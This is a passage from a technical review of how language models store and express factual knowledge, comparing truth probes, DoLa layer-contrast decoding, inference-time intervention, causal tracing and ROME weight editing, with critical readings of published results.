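This is a contradiction, but another of the paper's examples is not. The model accepted that a poodle is a mammal while giving "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". That low probability is reasonable because "dog" is also right and more natural. A perfect validator would give "Yes" a probability near 1 for every right answer, leaving hardly any variation to correlate with answer confidence.

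*RankAlign* trains a model to put its "Yes" probabilities in the same order as its answer probabilities. This raised the correlation between the two by 0.32 on average, more than training the generator to follow the validator did. For Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA, the correlation among right answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers that the validator accepted fell from 64 to 40 percent. The generator also got worse, with its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) falling from 0.53 to 0.10. The losses were much smaller in other cases, including the generator's accuracy on TriviaQA in the Llama models, but the Gemma result shows that two scores can agree more while both become less accurate.

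### A theorem about choosing among right answers

Three of the four researchers behind that method later worked out how the two scores *should* differ (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*). Their analysis starts with an idealized agent that is uncertain which responses to a prompt are right. This agent assigns a probability to every way of dividing the responses into right and wrong. Its truth score for a response $y$, written $p_V(y)$, is the total probability of the divisions in which $y$ is right.

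To generate a response, the agent draws one of these divisions according to its probability and then picks a response that is right in that division. A policy determines which one it picks, for example the most common wording. Let $\bar{\pi}(y)$ be the average probability that the policy gives to $y$ when $y$ is right. The agent's answer confidence is then

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,\bar{\pi}(y)$$

The equation, a step in the proof, gives the exact relation between the two quantities. A policy that chooses evenly among the four primes below 10 gives each one a $\bar{\pi}$ of 1/4. If a question has only one right answer, with only one wording, $\bar{\pi}$ is 1 and the two scores are equal.

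For a real model, nobody can observe the policy directly. The theorem gets around this by also asking the agent for a *wrong* answer. Its probability of giving $y$ in that case is

$$p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,\bar{\pi}'(y)$$

where $\bar{\pi}'$ is the corresponding average for the policy that chooses among wrong answers. Dividing one equation by the other gives the theorem:

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\bar{\pi}'(y)}{\bar{\pi}(y)}$$

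If the agent's preference for common wordings is the same whether it is asked for right or wrong answers, $r$ is 1 and the preference cancels out.

One question in the paper is what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 90 percent sure that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, and gives the remaining 10 percent to "stroke" being the only correct answer. When it gives one of the first two answers, it says "heart attack" nine times out of ten, whether it is trying to be right or wrong.

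| Response | Truth score | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/9 |

The agent is slightly more likely to say "stroke" than "myocardial infarction", although it considers "myocardial infarction" nine times as likely to be right. The ratio in the last column recovers the correct odds for all three answers. But if the agent chose evenly between the first two when asked for a wrong answer, their ratios would be 16.2 and 1.8. Bringing both back to 9 would require multiplying them by the factor $r$, which would then be 5/9 and 5 respectively, and Rodriguez and colleagues concede that nobody can realistically estimate $r$ for a language model.

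The theorem also assumes that the set of responses is finite, that each response is either right or wrong, and that every truth score lies strictly between 0 and 1. All three ways of questioning the agent must rely on the same beliefs. When asked for a right answer, the agent must never give one that is wrong in the division it has drawn, and when asked for a wrong answer, it must never give one that is right in that division. Strictly speaking, the theorem must also exclude divisions in which all responses or none are right, because one of the policies would have nothing to choose from. Language models don't meet these conditions in general, and the researchers use the theorem as a guide to what consistency would look like.

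### How much of the gap a policy explains

The theorem suggests correcting a model's confidence in an answer by subtracting the log-probability it gives the same response when asked for a wrong answer. The researchers compared this with a correction that needs less computation, which subtracts the response's log-probability when no question is given and resembles the method of Holtzman and colleagues. With no further training, they tested both corrections on three tasks: following detailed instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category. The table gives the AUROC within each prompt, which is essentially $K$. The Python task used Gemma-4-31B, and the other two used Gemma-2-9B.

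| Score | Instructions | Python | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 57.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Corrected by the wrong-answer prompt | 64.5 | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| Corrected by the response's probability alone | 81.0 | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| The model's own verdict | 78.4 | 90.8 | 94.9 |

With the better of the two corrections, answer confidence did as well as the model's verdict on the instructions task. The correction closed about half of the gap on categories and less than a third of it on Python. Part of the model's apparent failure to produce answers it can recognize is therefore a preference for common responses. The correction that follows from the theorem was the better one on only one of the three tasks, so the results support the general idea of correcting for frequency more than the exact formula. The correction that needs less computation also lowered the correlation with the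 model's verdicts on Python from 0.34 to 0.22, although the paper claims an improvement on all tasks.

All three tasks allow many right answers, so a policy for choosing among them could explain a lot. It could explain much less on the single-answer questions of Gekhman and colleagues. Since $\bar{\pi}$ can't exceed 1, an agent of the kind in the theorem never has confidence in an answer that exceeds its truth score for that answer. On the Volvo question, Gemma gave "BMW" an answer probability of 0.761, while the probe gave it a score of 0.024. If the probe's score were the model's belief, no policy for choosing among right answers could produce these numbers.

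The same reasoning applies to right answers that the models never produced. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of all wordings of that answer must add up to the agent's belief in it. If no wording appears in 1,000 samples, that belief is very probably below 0.003, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above everything the model produced. A generator that always outputs its best guess would also violate the theorem's formula, but it would output the answer it believed in most. So for these unproduced answers, either the generator doesn't use information in the activations, or the probe responds to something other than the model's belief.

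## Do probing and contrastive decoding measure the same quantity?

Probe scores and contrast scores measure different quantities, because a probe scores a finished statement and layer contrast scores a single token the model has not yet written. Both scores could still depend on the same stored fact. If they did, a probe could predict when layer contrast will help, and a successful contrast would be evidence about the model's truth judgments.

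| | Truth probe | Layer contrast (DoLa) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A finished statement, or a question with a proposed answer | A question or unfinished sentence |
| Token position | End of the statement or answer | Just before each new token |
| Output | One score between 0 and 1 for the whole statement | A log ratio for each token that passes the cutoff |
| Truth labels | Needed to fit the direction (CCS needs them only to tell which end means "true") | Not part of the formula, but needed to choose the block of layers on a validation set |
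| Directions it can see | Any direction in the residual stream at the chosen layer | Only those in which the output head separates the candidate tokens |

The last row follows from the formula for the contrast score. Let $w_t$ be the output head's weights for token $t$, and $n(h)$ the residual stream after the normalization step that comes before the output head. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

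$$C(a) - C(b) = (w_a - w_b) \cdot \left[n(h_N) - n(h_M)\right]$$

A single direction, $w_a - w_b$, therefore determines which of the two tokens the contrast favors. With $k$ candidates above the cutoff, at most $k-1$ directions in LLaMA-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream matter, while a probe can use any direction that separates the labels.

This difference can be large. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied how models count the items in a prompt. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly from vectors averaged over the items ($R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect), but the vocabulary readout of the same vectors gave the right number at most 23.4 percent of the time. At the position where the model writes its answer, the readout's accuracy peaked at 41.6 percent. $R^2$ and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the paper also found that the probe's directions were orthogonal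 to the output head's weights. If a model stored truth in this way, a contrast between two vocabulary readouts would miss it.

Some truth-related directions do affect the output head's token scores. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists one in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that mainly raises the scores of tokens such as "truth" and "Truth". Raising those scores wouldn't help DoLa choose an answer, though, because it doesn't favor "Olympia" over "Seattle".

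### One store, two pathways or two proxies

In the simplest view, a model stores each fact once and the two methods read it out differently. Both methods use the same residual stream, and in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the weights that recall an attribute also produce the truth signal. Differences in difficulty could explain why the two readouts disagree. Davidson and colleagues point out that verification usually requires choosing between a few tokens, whereas answering requires generating a whole sequence, and each step adds difficulty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognize the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests even when they can't generate them. This suggests that the model stores the fact but the question is too weak a cue to retrieve it.

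This view also predicts that both kinds of score will fail on facts the model never encountered. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. For the 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes scored 80 and 83 percent on two sets of facts from the training data, but 61 and 64 percent on two sets about later events. A score based on normalized output probabilities fell from 63 and 57 percent to 28 and 25. However, the later sets contain only questions that three OLMo models had answered wrongly in every attempt, which lowers the output score by design. Both scores would also drop if they relied on separate pathways that had learned from the same texts.

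The evidence for partly separate pathways comes from studies of model components. Elhelo and colleagues could switch off a model's ability to use a fact in one format while largely preserving it in others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified the components a model uses for three judging tasks (grammar, entailment and sentence similarity), then measured how many of them it also uses to verify factual claims. Gemma-3-12B used far more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did. The overlap with factual recall was specific to the Gemma-3 family, so the pathways may be largely separate in some models but not in others. However, none of the three judging tasks is about truth, so the components may reflect a general ability to give verdicts.

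A more skeptical view is that both methods measure proxies. A probe learns whatever separates the labeled statements, and a layer contrast favors any token whose probability rises in late layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens start to rise sharply at the same layer, so a contrast with an earlier layer does little to identify the correct one.

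This objection is stronger against layer contrast than against probes. Layer contrast boosts any token whose probability rises in the later layers, whether it makes the answer true or false. A good probe can rank a true answer above a false one that the model is almost certain to give, so the model's output probability alone can't explain the probe's results.

### The argument from shared success

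The probe-based method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) and DoLa have both made the same model more truthful on the same benchmark, but this does not show that they bring out the same hidden knowledge. The probe-based method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer.

The researchers paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of each pair. Most heads carried little information, but the best probe classified 83.3 percent of the held-out pairs correctly. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output $x_h$ at every token the model generated:

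$$x_h \rightarrow x_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the truth direction for that head, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its activations along this direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They preferred 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$. For $\theta_h$ they used the mass-mean direction, which worked better than the probe's weights.

Li and colleagues present a 40-point difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy as the gap between what LLaMA-7B "knows" and what it outputs. The two figures have different baselines. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that labeled every answer false would be right 56 percent of the time. That baseline doesn't apply to generated answers. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore come from comparing judging answers with generating them.

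The table compares the two methods on LLaMA-7B, in percent. Each paper measured its own baseline.

| Method | TruthfulQA, MC1 | Free answers judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding, as measured by Li and colleagues | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| Inference-time intervention | 25.9 | 49.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 32.5 | 49.5 |
| Worked examples and intervention | 32.5 | 53.5 |
| Plain decoding, as measured by Chuang and colleagues | 25.6 | 30.4 |
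| DoLa | 32.2 | 42.1 |

The intervention hardly changed how often the model ranked the correct option first (MC1), but it raised the share of truthful free answers by 17.5 points. DoLa improved MC1 much more and the share of truthful answers less. If both methods strengthened the same signal by different amounts, we would expect the stronger method to improve both measures more.

Prompting with worked examples matched DoLa on MC1 and the intervention on truthfulness without reading or contrasting any layers, so a good TruthfulQA score is weak evidence about how a method works. The intervention's directions also came from TruthfulQA, using about 5 percent of its questions in this comparison, and Chuang and colleagues used TruthfulQA scores to choose DoLa's block of layers.

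### How different routes lead to the same score

The intervention adds the same vector for every question, and Li and colleagues note that it can be built permanently into the model's parameters. It therefore can't contain the information that Olympia, rather than Seattle, is the capital of Washington State. It can only make the model use its own information differently, or shift its answers toward a style that scores higher on the benchmark. DoLa's adjustment, by contrast, depends on how the probabilities of particular tokens change for that question.

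Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −10 to the true option, −8 to a false one and −9 to "I have no comment" (these numbers are invented). It outputs the false answer and also gets the question wrong on MC1, which compares only the listed options. A constant shift toward caution might raise "I have no comment" to −7. The model's free answer would then count as truthful, but its MC1 answer would still be wrong. A method that instead raised the true option to −7 would correct both answers.

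Li and colleagues found that stronger interventions produce more "I have no comment" answers. Their combined score for truthful and informative answers was 43.5 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for truthfulness alone. These figures imply that additional uninformative answers account for less than half of the intervention's 17.5-point gain. The rest could come from better use of knowledge, or from features that true answers to TruthfulQA questions share. Since the questions target misconceptions, a general tendency to reject the expected answer would often help.

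The intervention's combined score is higher than DoLa's, but we can't tell which method did better on this measure because the two papers seem to calculate it differently. Chuang and colleagues' figures match the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, whereas Li and colleagues appear to multiply the two overall percentages. If so, about 89 percent of the intervention's answers were informative, and the share that were both could be as low as 37.7 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for DoLa.

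Some evidence suggests that the intervention's directions also work outside TruthfulQA. Without retraining, they raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than one false answer written by GPT-4. The gains don't show that the model recalls more facts when it writes freely.

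A better test would compare which questions each method corrects. Suppose that neither method made a truthful answer untruthful. The intervention then corrected 17.5 percent of the free answers and DoLa corrected 11.7 percent. If the two worked independently, both would have corrected about 24 of the 817 questions. If DoLa corrected only questions that the intervention also corrected, the overlap would be about 96. The published totals are consistent with either overlap.

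The two methods may also succeed together only in one generation of models. *Steering off Course* tested DoLa on TruthfulQA and FACTOR and found that most of its improvements were not statistically significant outside the first LLaMA models and Pythia. Probes still separate true from false statements in many of the newer models, so whatever they detect is not enough to make DoLa work.

### Being an answer and being the right answer

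Adding any answer to a question changes the model's activations, whether or not the answer is correct. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, separated this general change from the change that goes with a correct answer. Let $h(q,a)$ be the normalized vector at the end of a question and answer, with $a^+$ as the right answer and $\varnothing$ as no answer. They computed two differences for each question:

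$$d_{\text{answer}} = h(q,a^+) - h(q,\varnothing), \qquad d_{\text{correct}} = h(q,a^+) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} h(q,w)$$

Here $W$ is the set of wrong options. If every answer shifts the vector by $g$, and right answers add a further $r$ while wrong answers add a further $u$, then the first difference is $g + r$ and the second is $r - u$, so $g$ cancels only in the second. The researchers averaged each difference over 50 labeled questions and scored each option by its vector's dot product with the resulting direction. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the correct option scored highest in ARC-Challenge, the hard part of the ARC science exam.

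| Model | Length-corrected log-probability | Direction for being an answer | Direction for being the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 35.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4 | 27.6 | 66.5 |

Choosing among four options by the direction for being an answer gave close to 25 percent accuracy in two models, about the same as guessing. Yet this direction was far more consistent from question to question than the direction for correctness. A strong, stable direction that appears whenever a model sees a right answer may therefore have almost nothing to do with correctness.

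Armstrong and colleagues also pooled 1,999 question-answer pairs for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. Pooling puts log-probability at a disadvantage because its values aren't comparable between questions, but the table shows that the direction has a similar advantage within questions. However, only the direction used labeled examples. The paper also claims that the right option scored higher than all three others on 69.3 percent of the questions, which conflicts with the 61.1 percent accuracy it reports for this model.

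Layer contrast has a similar problem with its baseline. Subtraction isolates correctness only if the baseline resembles a plausible wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa's early readout was almost uniform, so its baseline effectively contains no answer, much like $h(q,\varnothing)$.

A direction calibrated on ARC raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points over log-probability in the three small models, while one calibrated on TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45. In the two smaller Llama and Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.09, though noise from using only 50 examples would make any two directions look less similar than they are. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent factual correctness and "calibrated truthfulness" separately, but the TruthfulQA direction could also reflect the style of that benchmark's true answers. In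 either case, an intervention trained on TruthfulQA, such as the one by Li and colleagues, would not necessarily strengthen the signal that identifies correct facts elsewhere.

Even the correctness direction did not help choose among answers the model wrote itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and chose the one that scored highest along the ARC direction. Accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for plain decoding and 46.7 percent for choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one. They attribute this to the change in format, since the ARC answers were short and the generated ones were often longer.

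### A test nobody has run

No published study appears to score the same facts with both a truth probe and a layer contrast. Ye and colleagues compared probes with output probabilities, and Huang and colleagues compared readouts with layer contrast. In the closest study, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) worked with models that answer questions about images. They trained probes at every layer to predict whether the model's answer was right, and measured the readout's margin between the right token and the highest-scoring alternative on the same items. The best probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 in two of three models, while the margin reached 0.72, 0.70 and 0.63 across the three models.

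Those figures don't show whether probing and contrastive decoding measure the same quantity, because Mann and colleagues didn't subtract one layer's readout from another's, and their probes predicted the model's success rather than the truth of a statement. The margin is also hard to interpret because it is defined using the known right answer, so at the last layer its sign alone should nearly determine whether the model is right.

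A decisive test would use one model and a large set of facts with single-token answers. For every candidate answer and every layer, researchers would record a probe score after the completed statement and a contrast score before the answer token. They would then select equal numbers of items from eight groups, defined by whether the answer is true or false, whether its final probability is high or low, and whether its probability rises in early or late layers. One group would contain true answers with a low final probability that had been higher in an earlier layer. Researchers would select the items using one wording of the question and measure the scores using another, so that chance fluctuations don't decide which group an item belongs to.

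The contrast score will follow the late rise by definition. The informative results are whether the late rise is related to truth, and whether the probe score varies with the late rise when truth and probability are held constant.

| Measurement | One store, two readouts | Partly separate pathways | Two proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late rise of true and false answers with the same final probability, before balancing the groups | Larger for true answers | Larger for true answers | About the same |
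| Probe scores of true and false answers in the balanced groups | Higher for true answers | Higher for true answers | About the same |
| Correlation of the two scores among true answers with the same final probability | Positive | Near zero | Near zero, unless both depend on the same shortcut |
| Effect of switching off components needed to recall a fact | Both scores get worse at identifying the true answer | Mainly the contrast score gets worse | Little change, since neither score tracked truth |

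With 1,000 items, a correlation near zero would have an uncertainty of about ±0.06, small enough to distinguish it from a moderate correlation. The last row is necessary because correlation can't distinguish one store from two stores that encode the same facts equally well. The search for components must not exclude those that both tasks share, because that would make the tasks look separate by construction. A mixed outcome is also possible, such as a probe that tracks truth and a contrast score that does not.

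The probe and the contrast score use different token positions, so a disagreement between them might come from the position rather than the method. As a control, researchers could also ask the model whether each completed statement is true and contrast the layers' scores for the words "True" and "False". If this contrast agreed with the probe but the contrast for answer tokens did not, the position or the task would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

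The other control is for flat readouts. Where the earlier readout is almost uniform, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the layers DoLa selects, late rise measures the same thing as final probability, so the two can't vary independently. To separate them, researchers would need other layers, a model with more informative readouts, or a separately trained translation from each layer to the vocabulary. They should also repeat the test in several model families, because Gemma and Qwen verify claims differently, which suggests that the answer may vary by model.

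## Which layers "know" a fact, and according to which measurement?

Researchers who train truth probes often conclude that models represent truth in their middle layers, while DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters in the late ones. The two claims come from different token positions, so they don't answer the same question. In "The city of Paris is in France.", a truth probe reads a vector at the final period, while DoLa reads the vectors at "in".

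A middle layer can therefore contain a truth judgment at the period even if the readout at "in" settles on "France" only near the end of the network. The claims conflict only if the late readout is taken to mean that the fact first appears in late layers. A vector in layer 15 depends only on vectors from layers 0 to 14 at its own and earlier positions. If a probe at layer 15 really detects whether Paris is in France, some information linking the two must already exist in those earlier layers. Late layers can still be where this information reaches the prediction.

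### The end of a finished statement

In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the layer 15 vectors over the closing punctuation. This was the deepest layer where their patching experiment had found a strong effect at the end of the statement. True and false statements started to separate before that, in early-middle layers, though complicated statements, such as two claims joined by "and", separated later. Using other layers between the early-middle and late-middle ones hardly changed the overall results. The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. When they used the last word instead of the punctuation, the vectors sometimes clustered by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" lay together whether true or false.

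These statements were all simple. Poulis and colleagues tested how much the depth depends on the task by training a probe at every layer on statements that take progressively more steps to check. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

| Kind of statement | Example | Where truth becomes linearly readable |
|---|---|---|
| City facts, including negated and joined ones | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
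| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five or six cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late layers |
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48." | Late layers |

The probe was almost perfect from layer 4 for plain city facts, but its AUROC for one-step arithmetic was only about 0.65 at layer 12. Results for the two-city count resembled those for city facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Whether truth is found in the middle layers therefore depends on the kind of sentence as well as the model.

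A late layer that works for one task may use a different direction for another. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city count had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city count, while a probe trained on the five-city count reached 0.82. The layer therefore contained a signal that the first probe's direction missed. The harder statements were also longer, and the probes used only the last token. The model may represent a count at another position, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

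Instructions also affect the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct and ends in "Answer:". For the city facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles, whereas directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. Replacing the final colon with a period gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge, so the colon doesn't explain the difference.

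The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to cities. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on bare city facts and 1.0 with the question. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to bare facts but reached 0.96 with the question. One possible reason is that "Answer:" both ends the judged statement and comes right before the answer, so a probe there may partly detect that the model is about to write "yes" or "no". The study did not analyze the models' outputs, so its results can't distinguish this from a clearer judgment of truth.

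### The token before an answer

Chuang and colleagues supported their claim about late layers with the Nobel Prize example and a count. For the count, they ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labeled names and recorded, for each token, which even-numbered layer's readout differed most from the final distribution.

| Layer whose readout differs most from the final one | Before a name | Before any other token |
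|---|---|---|
| 0 (the embedding) | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| 2 to 20 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 22 to 30 | 57.6% | 21.6% |

For a quarter of the name tokens, the most distant readout came from layer 30, two layers before the end, so much of the prediction must have changed in those two layers. This is good evidence that predictions of names change late more often than other predictions do. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of facts, because the model was processing text that other people had written, and a name in such text is often something the model could not have learned, such as who gave an interview that day.

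DoLa subtracts the readout of the layers it selects, so it is a mistake to read them as the location of the facts. Chuang and colleagues also chose different ranges of layers for different tasks.

| Model | Layers | Subtracted range on TruthfulQA | Subtracted range on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 16–30 | 0–14 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 20–38 | 0–18 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 40–58 | 0–18 |
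| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 60–78 | 0–18 |

The other tasks are FACTOR, GSM8K, StrategyQA and a set of open-ended chatbot questions. The last two reused the layer range selected on GSM8K. The choice was similar for MPT-7B, a 32-layer model from another company, with the last quarter of the network selected for TruthfulQA and layers 2 to 6 for FACTOR and GSM8K.

We can write the contrast score as a sum of the changes from one layer to the next:

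$$\log\frac{q_N(t)}{q_M(t)} = \sum_{k=M+1}^{N} \log\frac{q_k(t)}{q_{k-1}(t)}$$

In LLaMA-7B, the score contains the changes made by two layers if $M$ is 30, and by thirty layers if $M$ is 2. In the second case, the score can't be used to tell which of the thirty raised the token's probability. The low ranges on FACTOR and GSM8K are therefore compatible with the facts being added at almost any layer.

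Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the form of the answers. TruthfulQA has short options in which most words matter, while FACTOR has long sentences full of ordinary words, and they believe contrasting with low layers works better for such sentences. If they are right, the best range of layers depends partly on how many ordinary words an answer contains. The best choice can also vary within a task. When they looked for the best single layer to subtract in LLaMA-65B, it was layer 36 for one half of the TruthfulQA questions and layer 72 for the other half.

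### Recall before the answer position

Neither measurement traces where an answer comes from. For that, researchers interfere with the model's computation and watch what happens to the prediction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of patching. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" once normally and once with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". They then repeat the noisy run with one vector $h$ from the normal run put back. The indirect effect of that vector is

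$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy},\,h}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})$$

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Putting back a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, restored 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. (The match with Marks and Tegmark's layer 15 is a coincidence, since the model and token position are different.) Most of the effect at the subject came from MLPs, whose contributions restored up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Vectors in the last layers, just before the answer, also had strong effects, which is expected so close to the output.

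Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how information gets from the subject to the answer. They used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and about as many for the 28-layer GPT-J. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", their account has three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector over the last token of its name.
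2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention in upper layers uses the relation to pick out the right attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector and writes it at the last position.

To test the first step, they took the top 50 tokens in the vocabulary readout of the subject's vector and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. In the upper layers, close to half did. Canceling the output of early MLPs over the subject lowered this share by about 88 percent, while canceling attention there lowered it by less than 30 percent.

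For the other two steps, they prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several neighboring layers. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. For 68 percent of the facts, the attention update at the last position had the model's answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with 31 percent for the MLP updates.

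A late change before the answer can therefore occur because attention moves information that was already present at another token. "Apple" becomes probable at "by" when attention retrieves it, although the information about Beats Music has been available at the subject since much earlier layers. This also resolves the apparent conflict with truth probes. The vector at the period of a finished statement can draw on the same enriched subject in a middle layer, and this does not depend on late layers producing an answer at another position.

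The details differ between models, and the experiments above cover only older ones. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that the associations were more concentrated in attention in Qwen-type models. Attention may also store some associations in GPT-2 and GPT-J. In 30 and 39 percent, respectively, of the cases where attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to that answer.

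### Why tracing did not predict where to edit

If a fact sits in the MLPs of certain middle layers, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, which treats an MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that stands for the subject goes in, and $Wk$, which carries its attributes, comes out. To replace this output with a new vector $v$, they change the matrix to

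$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the effect on other subjects small. On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 percent of the time before editing and 99.8 percent afterwards.

Successful edits at one layer don't show that the fact was there, because edits elsewhere might work equally well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact in GPT-J, using 652 facts that the model knew. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and a related method edit. They compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well an edit at that layer worked, which they measured by the rewrite score

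$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

If tracing identified the best place to edit, edits should succeed more where tracing effects are larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. Tracing effects explained 1.6 percent of the variation in edit success, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent, and both together explained 94.8 percent.

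These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because rewrite scores varied little between layers. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7 percent presumably comes from the last layer's poor result. Still, Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, so the high scores probably don't fully explain it. They also designed an editing task that closely matches tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer after noise has hidden the subject. Tracing results were somewhat related to success on this task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

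One possible reason is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds +4 for "Seattle" to the vector at "Space Needle", and attention reads this vector at layer 18. An edit at layer 12 can add −4 for "Seattle" and +4 for "Paris", which changes the answer to "Paris" even though layer 12 never stored anything about the Space Needle. An edit at any layer before attention reads the vector can cancel what earlier layers added. This is consistent with the poor result at the last layer, where no later attention can carry a change from the subject to the answer.

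The mismatch refutes the idea that a strong tracing effect identifies which weights to change, and the reverse idea that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored. It doesn't refute causal tracing itself, which measures how much a vector helps to restore an answer.

### Choosing an option and naming its letter

Multiple-choice questions separate the content of an answer from the token that expresses it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer four-option questions, using school science questions and a simple task about colors. The models had to reply with a letter.

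The researchers trained a four-way probe to identify the winning option. The probe succeeded from intermediate layers on at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the words that introduce the answer. They then shuffled the letters without moving the option texts, so the correct text might be labeled C instead of A, and retested the probe without retraining it. At the line break, it still identified the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in late layers, it identified the letter but no longer the position. The models seem to choose a text first and attach the letter to it afterwards.

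Comparing layers at the last position would show only the answer letter's rise in the late layers. Someone could mistake this rise for the moment when the model computes the answer, even though the choice was readable several tokens and many layers earlier.

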